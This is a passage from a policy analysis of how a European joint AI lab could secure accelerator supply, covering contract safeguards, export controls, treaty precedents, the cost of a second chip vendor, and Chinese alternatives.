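A supplier might also treat the lab well to keep it as a customer. The table compares EFAI with a much larger European proposal and with the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter earnings. It assumes that EFAI spends its money evenly over five years and a euro is worth $1.15.

| Buyer | Planned spending | Per year | Share of the four companies' plans |
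|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI, first phase | Just over €1 billion | about €0.2 billion | 0.03% |
| "CERN for AI" proposal | €31.5 billion over three years | €10.5 billion | 1.7% |
| Four American companies | $725 billion in 2026 | about €630 billion | 100% |

At that rate, the four companies take about 14 hours to spend as much as EFAI's first phase. EFAI will also have less to spend on chips than the table suggests, because its partners will contribute partly in kind.

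The larger proposal is from the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that also wants the EU to invest in safeguards on chips. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated that Europe would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The superchips would cost €13 billion, and the rest of the budget would go on networking, buildings, staff, energy and operations. Google had reportedly already placed an order twice that size.

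A buyer of a given size has more leverage over a smaller supplier. Spread over three years, €13 billion is about €4.3 billion a year, or roughly a seventh of AMD's 2025 revenue. AMD would work hard to keep a customer spending that much, while Nvidia could replace it fairly easily. EFAI alone is too small to matter much to either company, except for publicity.

The lab's members could gain bargaining power by negotiating its supply as part of a larger purchase. The EU plans seven AI gigafactories with more than €30 billion of investment, about €10 billion of it public, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС планира седем нови гигафабрики за изкуствен интелект*. Agence Europe reports that France has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity in advance from a French site. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* says individual projects could receive up to €500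 million from the EU. Private consortia will buy most of the hardware, so governments would have to make better supply terms a condition of those grants.

For now, members have letters of intent, such as the Commission's with three American chip companies and one with the French government that AMD (2026) announced in April. Such letters rarely oblige suppliers to deliver chips.

### Promises in a contract

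A real contract can offer more protection, but most of it disappears if the supplier's government forbids the sale. The table covers five safeguards a lab could put in its contracts or charter and a sixth that only a government can offer.

| Safeguard | What breach would cost | Would an export order excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid capacity | A refund plus agreed damages, usually capped | Yes, though the lab can reclaim its money |
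| Stock of spare parts | Nothing, once the parts are in the lab's store | An order can stop refills but can't remove the stock |
| Source-code escrow | Damages for missing deposits; the supplier can't recall earlier ones | It can stop new deposits, and perhaps the release of old ones |
| Operation by the lab's own staff | Damages if the supplier skips the training | It can stop the supplier's help, while the staff carry on |
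| Bar on supplier votes | The supplier's vote would be invalid | Not relevant, because an order needs no vote |
| Treaty promise of licences | Protests and retaliation against the supplier state | The order would itself be the breach, unless the treaty allows it |

Prepayment helps most in a shortage. A supplier that has taken the money and promised delivery dates owes damages if it serves another customer first, but the damages have to be large enough to deter it. Suppose a lab orders chips for €200 million under a contract that caps damages for delay at 10%, or €20 million. If another buyer offers 15% more for the same chips, the supplier gains €30 million by selling to that buyer and is still €10 million ahead after paying the lab. The cap should therefore be higher than the premium that chips are likely to fetch in a shortage.

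An export order is different, because AMD can't promise to break American law. The UN convention on international sales applies to many cross-border contracts unless the parties opt out. Under it, a seller owes no damages if delivery was prevented by an obstacle that was beyond its control and that it couldn't reasonably have taken into account when it signed. A company signing in 2027 would struggle to argue that about American export controls, so its lawyers will write an explicit exception for them into the contract. The lab can still insist that the supplier apply for the licence promptly and return the money quickly if officials refuse. It could also keep the prepayment in a European escrow account until the chips arrive.

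China adopted decrees in 2026 that can severely penalize a foreign company for dropping a contract to obey another country's sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The EU could do something similar by extending its blocking statute. If US sanctions then required AMD to drop a contract, it would have to break either European or American law. It would presumably obey the US government, which licenses its exports everywhere else.

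Spare parts avoid this problem, but a full stock is expensive. At the 9% annual loss assumed earlier for planning, a lab that wanted to keep 11,400 chips working for five years would need

11,400 × 9% × 5 ≈ 5,100 replacements.

Juijn and colleagues estimate that a superchip costs about €65,000, or €32,500 for each of its two AI chips. At that price, the replacements would cost about €167 million, roughly what EFAI's private partners have pledged for a year. At Meta's lower failure rate of about 3%, they would cost €56 million. A lab would do better to install most of its spares immediately and use them, because they will be outdated by the fifth year.

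With source-code escrow, a neutral agent holds the code, build tools and documentation and gives them to the lab if the supplier stops supporting the software. The agent should be in a member state, since an American one would have to obey an American order not to release the code. Even then, releasing controlled code to the lab might require a licence, so the lawyers should settle that when the supplier deposits the code. Much of AMD's software is already public, so escrow is more useful for Nvidia's closed libraries and for firmware. But new firmware would still need the supplier's signature, and no supplier is likely to deposit its signing key, because a leak would endanger all its customers. The lab could instead ask for a sealed procedure that lets it install its own key if support ends.

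Staff who can run the machines are harder to take away than any document. The lab should hold all the administrator accounts, repair common faults itself, and open the vendor's remote connection only when it needs help. Otherwise the vendor can see a lot about how its machines are used. When the US Commerce Secretary told ASML in July that one of its most advanced machines might have reached China, the company replied that it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry, Casteels reports. Such a connection can help a customer prove its innocence, but it also means the vendor's government can ask the vendor for the data.

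Voting rules are easy to adopt and worth having. In an EDIC, the legal form EFAI's members have chosen, member states must jointly hold a majority of the votes, however much the others pay, but the statutes may admit private bodies. EFAI would therefore need its own rule to keep suppliers out. This would stop AMD from voting on its own contracts, but the directors could still worry about whether AMD would donate again.

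### Promises between governments

Only the supplier state can promise export licences. The closest recent precedent is AUKUS, the defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021, mainly to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. American arms-export rules slowed technology sharing among the three, so in December 2023 Congress authorised an exemption for Australia and Britain, on condition that they had export controls comparable to the American ones and gave American exporters a similar exemption. Australia passed a stricter law, Britain issued a matching general licence, and the American exemption took effect on 1 September 2024.

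Approved companies and agencies in the three countries can now exchange most defence items without a licence. Some sensitive technologies still need one, although officials are supposed to decide within 45 days. The exemption removes a common cause of delay, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell. The State Department can also change it, because it is an American regulation.

The United States has made the same kind of trade with the Netherlands. In September 2024, after the Dutch government had tightened its own rules, the United States left it to license two older ASML models. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the partisan newsletter amuse, gives this example and cites ASML's statements to investors. The MATCH Act would formalize such trades. The Commerce Department could lift its controls on an ally that adopted equivalent ones, and would have to restore them if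 the ally later weakened its rules.

A joint lab could probably get an exemption on similar terms. Its members would adopt the American rules on remote access and enforce them against the lab. In return, Washington would allow accelerator exports to the lab without individual licences. The members would have steadier supply, but they would have agreed in advance to let Washington decide which partners are forbidden.

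A licence wouldn't give the lab priority over American customers either. Under American law, the president must certify that transferring submarines to Australia won't degrade America's own undersea capabilities. A chip agreement could easily include a similar condition, and putting American buyers first has support. Eastland reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. But a year earlier Nvidia had lobbied against a bill that would have given American buyers priority for chips that might otherwise go to China.

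### A reserve outside the supplier's hands

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies less on promises because it owns a bank of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill the core of one large reactor. Donors, including the United States, the EU and a private American foundation, gave $150 million for it. The IAEA opened the site in 2017 and filled it by the end of 2019.

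A country can buy from the bank if it has lost its supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, can't buy elsewhere, and has a clean record under IAEA safeguards. It must pay the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to refill the stock. No country is known to have drawn on the bank, so its main value so far may be as a deterrent, because a supplier gains less by cutting off a customer who can turn to the bank.

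A country that drew uranium from a fuel bank would still need a company to turn it into fuel for its type of reactor. Chips from a bank would likewise need compatible servers, cooling and software. Chips also age much faster than uranium, so a stockpile would lose most of its value in a few years. Members could instead use, say, 1,500 accelerators for ordinary work at another public site and agree to transfer them to the lab in an emergency. Export law would still apply, so members would need to settle any American conditions on the transfer when they bought the chips.

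In 2011 the IAEA's board also approved a British scheme under which a supplier government promises not to block exports of uranium enrichment services except on non-proliferation grounds. A chip treaty could copy this by permitting refusals only if the lab's machines were serving a prohibited user, and letting an independent panel decide whether they were. The British scheme isn't known to have faced a serious dispute, so it offers useful wording but little evidence that the promise would hold.

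### ITER after the invasion of Ukraine

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute mostly in kind, with each member's industry making particular components. Under the 2006 agreement, any member except the EU, the host, may leave after ten years but still owes its share of the construction costs.

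Russia's share of ITER included a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU sanctioned much of the Russian economy, but Russia remained a member of ITER. The magnet left St Petersburg that November and reached the site in February 2023.

Russia's delivery of the magnet to ITER is the best evidence that a joint project can keep its supplies through a severe political crisis. It is only partly reassuring for an AI lab, because nobody except ITER could use the magnet, while a supplier could quickly sell accelerators to another buyer. Russia also had a reason to stay in ITER, since members share the project's results. If the United States joined an AI lab and supplied chips as its contribution, it would have a similar reason to stay, although it would also gain a vote.

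ITER's agreement was less effective at making a friendly government pay. The United States fell behind on its cash contributions in the late 2010s because Congress didn't appropriate enough money. Congress can also override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute, and in 1978 it made Euratom's fuel supply conditional on new talks despite an existing agreement. A treaty makes it more embarrassing for a government to refuse supply and gives the other members grounds to retaliate, but it can't guarantee that deliveries will continue.

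### An order half delivered

Suppose a lab has paid €160 million for 5,000 accelerators and received 2,000 when the vendor gets a letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic. The vendor stops delivery of the other 3,000 that evening. The contract would bind the vendor in a dispute over price or the delivery queue, but here it entitles the lab only to a refund of about €96 million, without damages.

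A treaty would require the supplier state to explain its actions, perhaps within 30 or 60 days, and a panel might later rule against it. The letters of intent would bind neither the company nor the state. The members could threaten to withhold memory or lithography, but they would probably decide that 3,000 chips didn't justify doing so.

The lab could still use the 2,000 chips it already had, the spares in its store, the code on its own servers and the staff who know how to run them. Early delivery is therefore more valuable than strong promises about late delivery. A lab offered either a 5% discount or the whole order six months sooner should usually take the earlier date, provided the building is ready for the machines.

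## What a second chip vendor would cost

A lab still waiting for 3,000 accelerators from one vendor could order them from another, but only if its code already runs well on the other vendor's chips. To keep that option open, the lab has to pay for a second source every year, even when the first vendor causes no problems.

A lab that adds a second chip vendor must pay staff to port its software and then maintain it on two kinds of hardware. The second vendor's chips may also deliver less computing for the money, and the lab may lose some of its volume discount from the first vendor. The lab can't normally combine the two vendors' clusters in one training run, because their chips run at different speeds and exchange data through different software.

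### An invented budget

The following figures are invented. A lab spends €1 billion on hardware over four years and gives 30% of it to a second vendor, whose chips do 15% less work per euro. The lab loses a 3% discount on the other €700 million, and porting its software costs €24 million a year.

€300 million × 15% = €45 million

€700 million × 3% = €21 million

€24 million × 4 = €96 million

The total is €162 million, or about 16% of the hardware budget. The performance and discount costs grow in line with the budget, but porting costs much the same for 1,000 chips as for 10,000. If it stays completely fixed, the second vendor costs

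6.6% + (€96 million ÷ hardware budget).

| Hardware budget | Lower performance | Lost discount | Porting | Total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.3 billion | €14 million | €6 million | €96 million | €116 million | 39% |
| €1 billion | €45 million | €21 million | €96 million | €162 million | 16% |
| €3 billion | €135 million | €63 million | €96 million | €294 million | 9.8% |
| €10 billion | €450 million | €210 million | €96 million | €756 million | 7.6% |

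Pooling would save money, because seven national labs that each ported their own software would spend €672 million on work that a joint lab could do once for €96 million. A bigger lab would write more code and pay somewhat more to port it, but even if porting cost twice as much at €10 billion, the total would be only 8.5%.

The smallest budget may be the closest to what EFAI can spend on chips. A lab with that budget would be unwise to pay by itself for a second vendor.

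The next table shows the total cost when one input is half or double its invented value and the others stay the same.

| Input | Total at €1 billion | Total at €10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Porting (€12–48 million a year) | €114–258 million | €708–852 million |
| Performance gap (7.5–30%) | €140–207 million | €531–1,206 million |
| Second vendor's share (15–60%) | €144–198 million | €576–1,116 million |
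| Lost discount (1.5–6%) | €152–183 million | €651–966 million |

Porting affects the result most at a budget of €1 billion, and the performance gap affects it most at €10 billion. The two cost the same at about €2.1 billion. A smaller lab should therefore look for ways to share its porting work, while a larger one should examine the chips' performance more closely.

Buying fewer of the second vendor's chips doesn't save a small lab much. If the €1 billion lab cut the second vendor's share to 5% and kept its full discount from the first, it would still spend €96 million on porting and lose €7.5 million to lower performance.

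### How well other vendors' chips train

The best public comparison of AMD and Nvidia is MLPerf Training, a set of tests in which companies train the same models to the same quality and report how long it took. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs it, lists 24 organisations in the June 2026 round, including Nvidia, AMD and Google but not Amazon.

AMD (2026) reports that its MI355X came within 5% of Nvidia's B200 at fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on Llama 2 70B, and within 6% at training the smaller Llama 3.1 8B from scratch. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 benchmark round, when AMD's newest chip only matched Nvidia's previous-generation H200 (Genkina, *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*).

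AMD chose tests that suited it, though. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026), an AMD engineering post, lists only three benchmarks, none of which uses a very large language model. AMD also entered a multi-server system for the first time in this round. Oracle's 512-GPU entry, which AMD says matched the scale of Nvidia's largest, did so only in one image-generation test. Nvidia used 8,192 GPUs to train both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. No competitor entered the DeepSeek test, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell Tops Every MLPerf 6.0 Training Benchmark*.

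In the MLPerf tests, AMD's chips are close to Nvidia's in speed on a single server, but no results compare them on a machine the size of EFAI's planned pool. Nvidia's newer GB300 was faster than AMD's chips in the tests that both companies entered. AMD's MI430X, which LUMI-AI will use, has no MLPerf results yet.

Software accounts for much of AMD's progress. In the seven months before the June round, the same MI355X chips became 19% faster at the fine-tuning test and 13% faster at the other test. A lab that bought a second fleet with a 15% performance gap could therefore see most of the gap disappear within a year, if AMD kept improving its software.

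The most useful evidence on Google's and Amazon's chips comes from Apple, which trains on other companies' accelerators and doesn't sell any. *AXLearn* (Lee, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software Apple built so that its engineers could train on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The paper explains that Apple couldn't rely on one vendor because any hardware can run short or change in price. The table gives the paper's results for training Llama 2 70B, with speeds per chip calculated from its totals. Megatron-LM is software that works only on GPUs.

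| Chips | Software | Tokens per second, per chip | Share of peak arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 Nvidia H100 | Megatron-LM | about 1,050 | 47% |
| 512 Nvidia H100 | AXLearn | about 890 | 40% |
| 512 Google TPU v5p | AXLearn | about 700 | 68% |
| 1,024 Amazon Trainium2 | AXLearn | about 365 | 25% |

A TPU did about two-thirds as much work as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 did about one-third. The last column suggests that Trainium2 had the most to gain from better software, since three-quarters of its peak arithmetic went unused. All three chips now have successors, so the figures are better evidence of how much vendors can differ than of which chip a lab should buy in 2027.

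### From speed to performance per euro

A slower chip can still be the better purchase if it is cheap enough. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) gives Google's hourly prices without a long contract, which work out at $4.20 for each TPU v5p and $11.06 for each H100. At those prices and Apple's speeds, a dollar buys

700 × 3,600 ÷ $4.20 ≈ 600,000 tokens on the TPU

1,050 × 3,600 ÷ $11.06 ≈ 340,000 tokens on the H100.

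The TPU is much better value in this comparison. But an H100 on a one-year contract cost only $2.35 an hour in March 2026, and at that price a dollar buys about 1.6 million tokens. A TPU would have to cost $1.57 an hour to match that. A large buyer would get a discount on TPUs too, so using the contract price only for the H100 isn't fair either. The example mainly shows that the terms a lab negotiates can matter more than the difference between the chips. These terms are usually confidential, so nobody outside the deals can replace the invented 15% with a reliable figure.

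Amazon claims its chips offer 30–40% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Amazon measured this itself, and the claim is harder to check because Amazon is absent from the MLPerf benchmarks. A lab that wants to own all its machines rather than rent from Google's or Amazon's cloud will probably have to choose between Nvidia and AMD anyway.

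The gap also depends on the workload. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of accelerator at running trained models and found that the best choice changed with the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of requests processed at once. According to its specifications, AMD's MI300X needs 19% less power than Nvidia's H100 for the same peak speed. But while generating text it drew 75–100% of its rated power, whereas Nvidia's chips drew 45–60% of theirs, so a lab might not see that saving on its electricity bill.

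A lab with two kinds of chip can send each job to the one that suits it. For a lab that does both simulation and AI, the second fleet might have no performance gap, because the MI430X has a large lead in simulation. The lab would lose this benefit whenever it had to run jobs on the less suitable chip because of a queue.

### Portable code and the people who maintain it

The invented budget leaves out any loss of speed on the first vendor's chips. The Apple results show that code written to run on several vendors' chips may be slower there. On H100s, Apple's portable software was about 15% slower than Megatron-LM at training the 70-billion-parameter model. It was about 5% slower on the newer B200 with a different model, but 20% faster on H100s with a small one. Lee and colleagues attribute the 70-billion-parameter result to finer control over scheduling in PyTorch, the framework beneath Megatron-LM,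 and accept the slowdown in exchange for portability.

At the €1 billion lab, a 5% slowdown on €700 million of hardware would cost €35 million, and a 15% slowdown €105 million. If AMD's 6% gap in MLPerf replaces the invented 15% and the vendors charge the same per chip, the second fleet's lower performance costs only €18 million. The total is then

€18 million + €35 million + €21 million + €96 million = €170 million.

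This total is close to the original €162 million, but partly by luck, because the discount and the porting cost are still invented. With the 15% slowdown, the total would be €240 million. A lab could avoid the slowdown by keeping separate, fully tuned code for each vendor. At €10 billion it almost certainly should, because even the 5% slowdown would cost €350 million, enough to pay many engineers.

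There is no good public figure for how many engineers it takes to support a second vendor's chips. At an assumed €200,000 each, €24 million a year would employ 120 people. Apple began AXLearn in late 2021 with a small team, and hundreds of its engineers have used it since, but Lee and colleagues don't say how many maintain it. They report that each kind of chip needs specially written code to perform at its best, and that people with rare skills must keep updating that code as the hardware changes.

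They also needed close help from Google, Amazon and Nvidia to find many faults. A lab that adds a second vendor may therefore add a second group of visiting engineers who learn its plans, which is one of the channels of influence the FTC staff described.

Some vendors require much more porting than others. Moving from Nvidia to AMD is usually easier than moving to a TPU, because AMD's ROCm imitates much of Nvidia's programming interface. AMD's training software, Primus, can also use Megatron-LM, so a lab may be able to keep some of its training code. Moving to a TPU took what the Gemma report calls "non-trivial porting effort", even though Google makes both Gemma and the TPU. At the extreme, Golden and colleagues found that compiling a program (translating it into instructions for the chip) took up to 5,000 times as long for some newer kinds of accelerator as for GPUs.

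A joint lab could save money by starting from public code. Apple has released AXLearn for free, though Lee and colleagues did not test it on AMD chips. AI coding tools may also reduce the cost, because engineers can check ported code against a version that already works.

### Anthropic's three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers and had nothing to do with the choice of chips. The other two affected only TPUs.

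One of the TPU bugs came from a faulty setting that occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. Anthropic rolled the setting back after eight days.

The other was much harder to find. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one. On the TPUs, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the system could identify different words as the most likely, and the most likely word was sometimes dropped. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug in Google's compiler. That bug returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic reversed the August change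 for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, and worked with Google's engineers on a permanent fix.

Anthropic tests every infrastructure change on all its platforms, but these bugs still got through. Using different kinds of hardware also slowed the diagnosis, because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms and the complaints didn't point to one cause. The company hasn't published how much this work costs or how many people do it.

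On the other hand, the TPU bugs did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms. If all of Anthropic's servers had used TPUs, more customers might have received bad answers. A second vendor makes faults more frequent but can keep a single fault from affecting every server.

These faults occurred when running finished models, where users complain if something breaks. A similar fault in training could be worse, since the only symptom might be a slightly weaker model after months of work. Microsoft's SIGMA team, which found wrong gradients in one vendor's software, needed four days to diagnose one numerical bug. A joint lab should probably repeat small training runs on both fleets and compare the results before starting a large run on the second fleet.

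### JUPITER and LUMI-AI

The invented budget also gives no price for splitting the hardware into two clusters. If the lab planned a 90-day run on its whole fleet, the same run on the first vendor's 70% would take

90 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 129 days.

If the lab split its chips between two vendors, each fleet could work on separate jobs, so the lab would lose little total capacity. But its largest job would take longer because it would have to run on only one fleet. Researchers have trained models across mixed chips, but the faster chips tend to sit idle until the slower ones finish, and few labs would risk an important run on such a system. The split would therefore hardly affect a lab that runs many medium-sized experiments, but it would slow every run for a lab that wants to train the largest possible model.

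EuroHPC avoids this problem by using one accelerator vendor per large machine and different vendors across its fleet. Germany's JUPITER uses Nvidia chips, while LUMI-AI and Alice Recoque will use AMD's. The table compares JUPITER with LUMI-AI. The prices come from EuroHPC JU (2023) and EuroHPC JU (2026), and JUPITER's chip count and speed come from insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025).

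| | JUPITER | LUMI-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | AMD MI430X, number not announced |
| Contract signed | October 2023 | August 2026 |
| Price, including maintenance | €273 million | €387.8 million |
| AI performance | Over 40 exaFLOP/s | Ten times the present LUMI's |
| Available to users | From September 2025 | Due in 2027 |

These figures can't show which vendor gives better value. JUPITER cost about €6.8 million per exaFLOP/s (a billion billion calculations a second). The present LUMI has about 12,000 older AMD accelerators with a combined peak of roughly 4.6 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so EuroHPC's tenfold increase would give LUMI-AI 46. If that means 46 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, which is probably the basis of JUPITER's figure, LUMI-AI will cost €8.4 million per exaFLOP/s. If it means 16-bit arithmetic, the 8-bit speed would typically be twice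 as high and the cost only €4.2 million. AMD therefore looks either a quarter more expensive than Nvidia or more than a third cheaper. The contracts are also nearly three years apart, and chips improve quickly. The machines have different purposes too, as LUMI's operators expect LUMI-AI to nearly double the present machine's capability for traditional supercomputing.

Alice Recoque may cost about the same as JUPITER, even though its listed price is twice as high. AMD (2025) puts Alice Recoque's overall cost at €544 million. Techzine's *Eviden to build first European exascale supercomputer for 273 million* reports that Eviden, which built JUPITER, gave a total of about €500 million for that machine, including five years of operating costs.

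EuroHPC has a second source for accelerators, but it still relies on a single French manufacturer to assemble JUPITER, Alice Recoque and LUMI-AI. That manufacturer is Bull, formerly Eviden's supercomputer business.

A second vendor would be cheap for EFAI if its members contribute hours on both Nvidia and AMD machines, because the second fleet has already been paid for from other budgets. EFAI would mainly have to pay for porting software, and could share some of that cost with the national computing centres, whose other users need the same software.

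### The F-35's second engine

Few buyers have published the cost of a second supplier in as much detail as the US Defense Department did for the F-35 fighter. In 1996, Congress required a second engine for the plane. Pratt & Whitney made the main engine, the F135, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce developed the second, the F136. Either would fit any F-35 without changes to the aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* (2010).

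Michael Sullivan of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated for Congress in *Joint Strike Fighter* (2010) that relying on the F135 engine alone would cost another $62.5 billion over its life, at 2002 prices. Competition would add $4.5 billion if one company received 70% of each year's orders, or $5.7 billion if two companies shared them equally.

| Extra cost | 70/30 split | 50/50 split |
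|---|---|---|
| Finishing the F136's development | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Higher production costs | $3.1 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Spare parts, training and workshops | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Total | $4.5 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Share of the single-engine cost | 7.2% | 9.1% |

Splitting engine production equally between two companies would cost more because each would build fewer engines and so learn less about building them cheaply. Chipmakers wouldn't face this problem, since one lab's order is a tiny part of their output.

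To repay the extra cost, competition would have to cut spending by 10.1% with a 70/30 split or by 12.6% with a 50/50 split. These figures are higher than the shares in the table partly because the government would pay most of the extra cost early and receive the savings over decades. If competition started two years later, the required savings would rise to 11.3–14.1%, because fewer engines would be left to compete for. A lab that adds a second vendor late would likewise have fewer purchases left on which to recover its porting costs.

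Savings of that size were plausible. When the same two American companies competed to supply engines for the F-16 and other fighters in the 1980s, the Air Force saved about 21% over the engines' life compared with its original estimate. But the Pentagon was by far the most important customer for those engines. A joint lab buys too little to expect a similar price cut from Nvidia, even if a second source improves the lab's bargaining position somewhat.

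The Defense Department stopped requesting money for the F136 in its 2007 budget, but Congress kept funding it until 2010. The department then calculated that it would need another $2.9 billion through 2016 before competition could begin, called this unaffordable, and ended the contract in April 2011. It also argued that the main engine was doing well and that the savings from competition probably wouldn't justify the cost.

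GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) criticises how the department reached this decision. The department's only full comparison of costs and benefits, from 2007, slightly favoured a single engine, but a partial update in 2009 slightly favoured competition. The $2.9 billion estimate covered only the first few years, and GAO had already found that it was neither detailed nor comprehensive. GAO warned that competition would be hard to justify if near-term costs always came first.

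In July 2014 the Pentagon grounded the whole F-35 fleet for almost two weeks after an engine caught fire on a runway. Having a second engine design is supposed to prevent a fault in one from grounding every aircraft, although the alternative engine, the F136, would probably not have been ready until about 2016.

The comparison is imperfect. The F-35's two engines were interchangeable, but accelerators are not. The government also had to pay to develop the F136, whereas AMD developed its chips at its own expense. Still, a joint lab would face the same political problem, because its members would pay for porting in the first years and might not benefit until a dispute much later. A finance ministry looking for savings could cut the second vendor before anything else, especially if the first vendor was performing well. EuroHPC's practice is harder to cancel, because it pays for its second vendor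 through machines that its members want anyway.

### What the money buys

A second vendor protects a lab against trouble with one company. If Nvidia raised its prices, delayed the lab's order or ended support, the lab could send its next order to AMD and move its most urgent work to the AMD chips it already had.

In the earlier invented example, a lab with no portable software could be overcharged by up to €350 million on a €1 billion upgrade. On that figure, a lab would recover the €162 million cost of its second vendor if the chance of such an overcharge was above

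€162 million ÷ €350 million ≈ 46%.

That is high for a vendor that also cares about its reputation. If four labs shared the porting equally, each would pay €90 million in total and the required chance would be about 26%. The calculation leaves out delays and faults, which also make a second vendor more worthwhile.

A second vendor gives the lab much less protection against a shortage further up the supply chain, because the vendors all rely on TSMC and the same three memory makers. AMD's MI355X, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's latest TPU even use the same type of memory, HBM3E. If an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories, every vendor would soon run short. A second vendor would help only if it had reserved more of the scarce supply and was willing to sell some to the lab.

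A second American vendor offers no protection against the US government. When BIS restricted Nvidia's sales to China in August 2022 and April 2025, it also restricted AMD's MI250 and MI308, so a Chinese customer that had split its orders between the two companies would have lost both suppliers at once.

This is a serious weakness, since governments were behind every refusal in the earlier cases. Having both AMD and Nvidia chips would help a lab in a dispute like CERN's with Microsoft, but not one in the position of Symphonie's owners.

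## What it would cost to leave one country's technology

A lab that wants protection from Washington can't depend on American chip companies. It could buy Chinese accelerators, design its own chip and have it made in Taiwan or South Korea, or help build a complete chip industry in its members' countries. The most expensive of these options would cost hundreds of times as much as the cheapest, and none would free the lab entirely from American law.

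### Chinese accelerators

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative, and the best evidence that they can train a large model comes from Huawei itself. In May 2025 its researchers described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They reported using 30% of the chips' peak computing speed and claimed results comparable to those of DeepSeek's R1, then one of the best open models. Meta reported 38–43% on Nvidia H100s for its largest Llama 3 model, though Llama 3 is a simpler type of model. Two months after the Pangu Ultra MoE paper, an anonymous critic published an analysis and accused Huawei of basing a smaller Pangu model on one from Alibaba, which Huawei denied.

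DeepSeek had more trouble. It had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese authorities had encouraged it to train R1's successor on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run and went back to Nvidia for training, while using Ascend to run the finished model. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and weaker software. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu announced an image generator that it had trained entirely on Ascend, but it was much smaller than a frontier language model. So Ascend can train serious models, at least with Huawei's close help, but most of the evidence comes from companies with reasons to praise it.

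According to the plan Huawei published in September 2025, the Ascend 950, due in 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022. To match the peak speed of 11,400 H100s, a lab would therefore need

11,400 × 1,980 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 22,600 Ascend 950s.

Huawei might be able to supply that many. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned about 600,000 of its main model, the 910C, for 2026. But Chinese companies want those chips too, and Beijing could tell Huawei to serve them first.

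Electricity would add to the cost. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs has 1.7 times the peak speed of Nvidia's 72-chip rack but draws 3.9 times the power. On those figures, computing power equal to 11,400 H100s would need about 21 megawatts on Huawei's system and 9 on Nvidia's. At €100 a megawatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about €10 million a year. Together with the €24 million a year assumed earlier for porting, the lab would pay about €34 million more a year, even if the chips cost no more for the same work.

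The American reaction could be a much bigger problem. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning that using them risked a violation. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably obtained the chips by violating the controls, because their design or manufacture relied on American technology without the required licence. Anyone who knowingly uses such goods can also be breaking American law. China's commerce ministry replied that companies helping to enforce the American measures might be breaking Chinese law.

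Malaysia soon came under this pressure. On 19 May a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. A lab that still depends on American chips might lose its supply from AMD if it bought even a few hundred Ascends as a precaution, so Ascends are a poor second source for it.

The lab would also become vulnerable to pressure from Beijing instead of Washington. China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant within days of a dispute with the Dutch government, and EFAI's members are closer to the United States than to China on most security questions.

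### A chip of the members' own

Europe has already tried to design a processor for its supercomputers. The European Processor Initiative began in December 2018 with €80 million and received another €70 million for a second phase. SiPearl, the French company that grew out of it, raised €130 million from investors. Its processor, Rhea1, was due in about 2021 or 2022, but SiPearl sent the final design to TSMC only in July 2025. The German supercomputer JUPITER opened that September without the section meant to use Rhea1.

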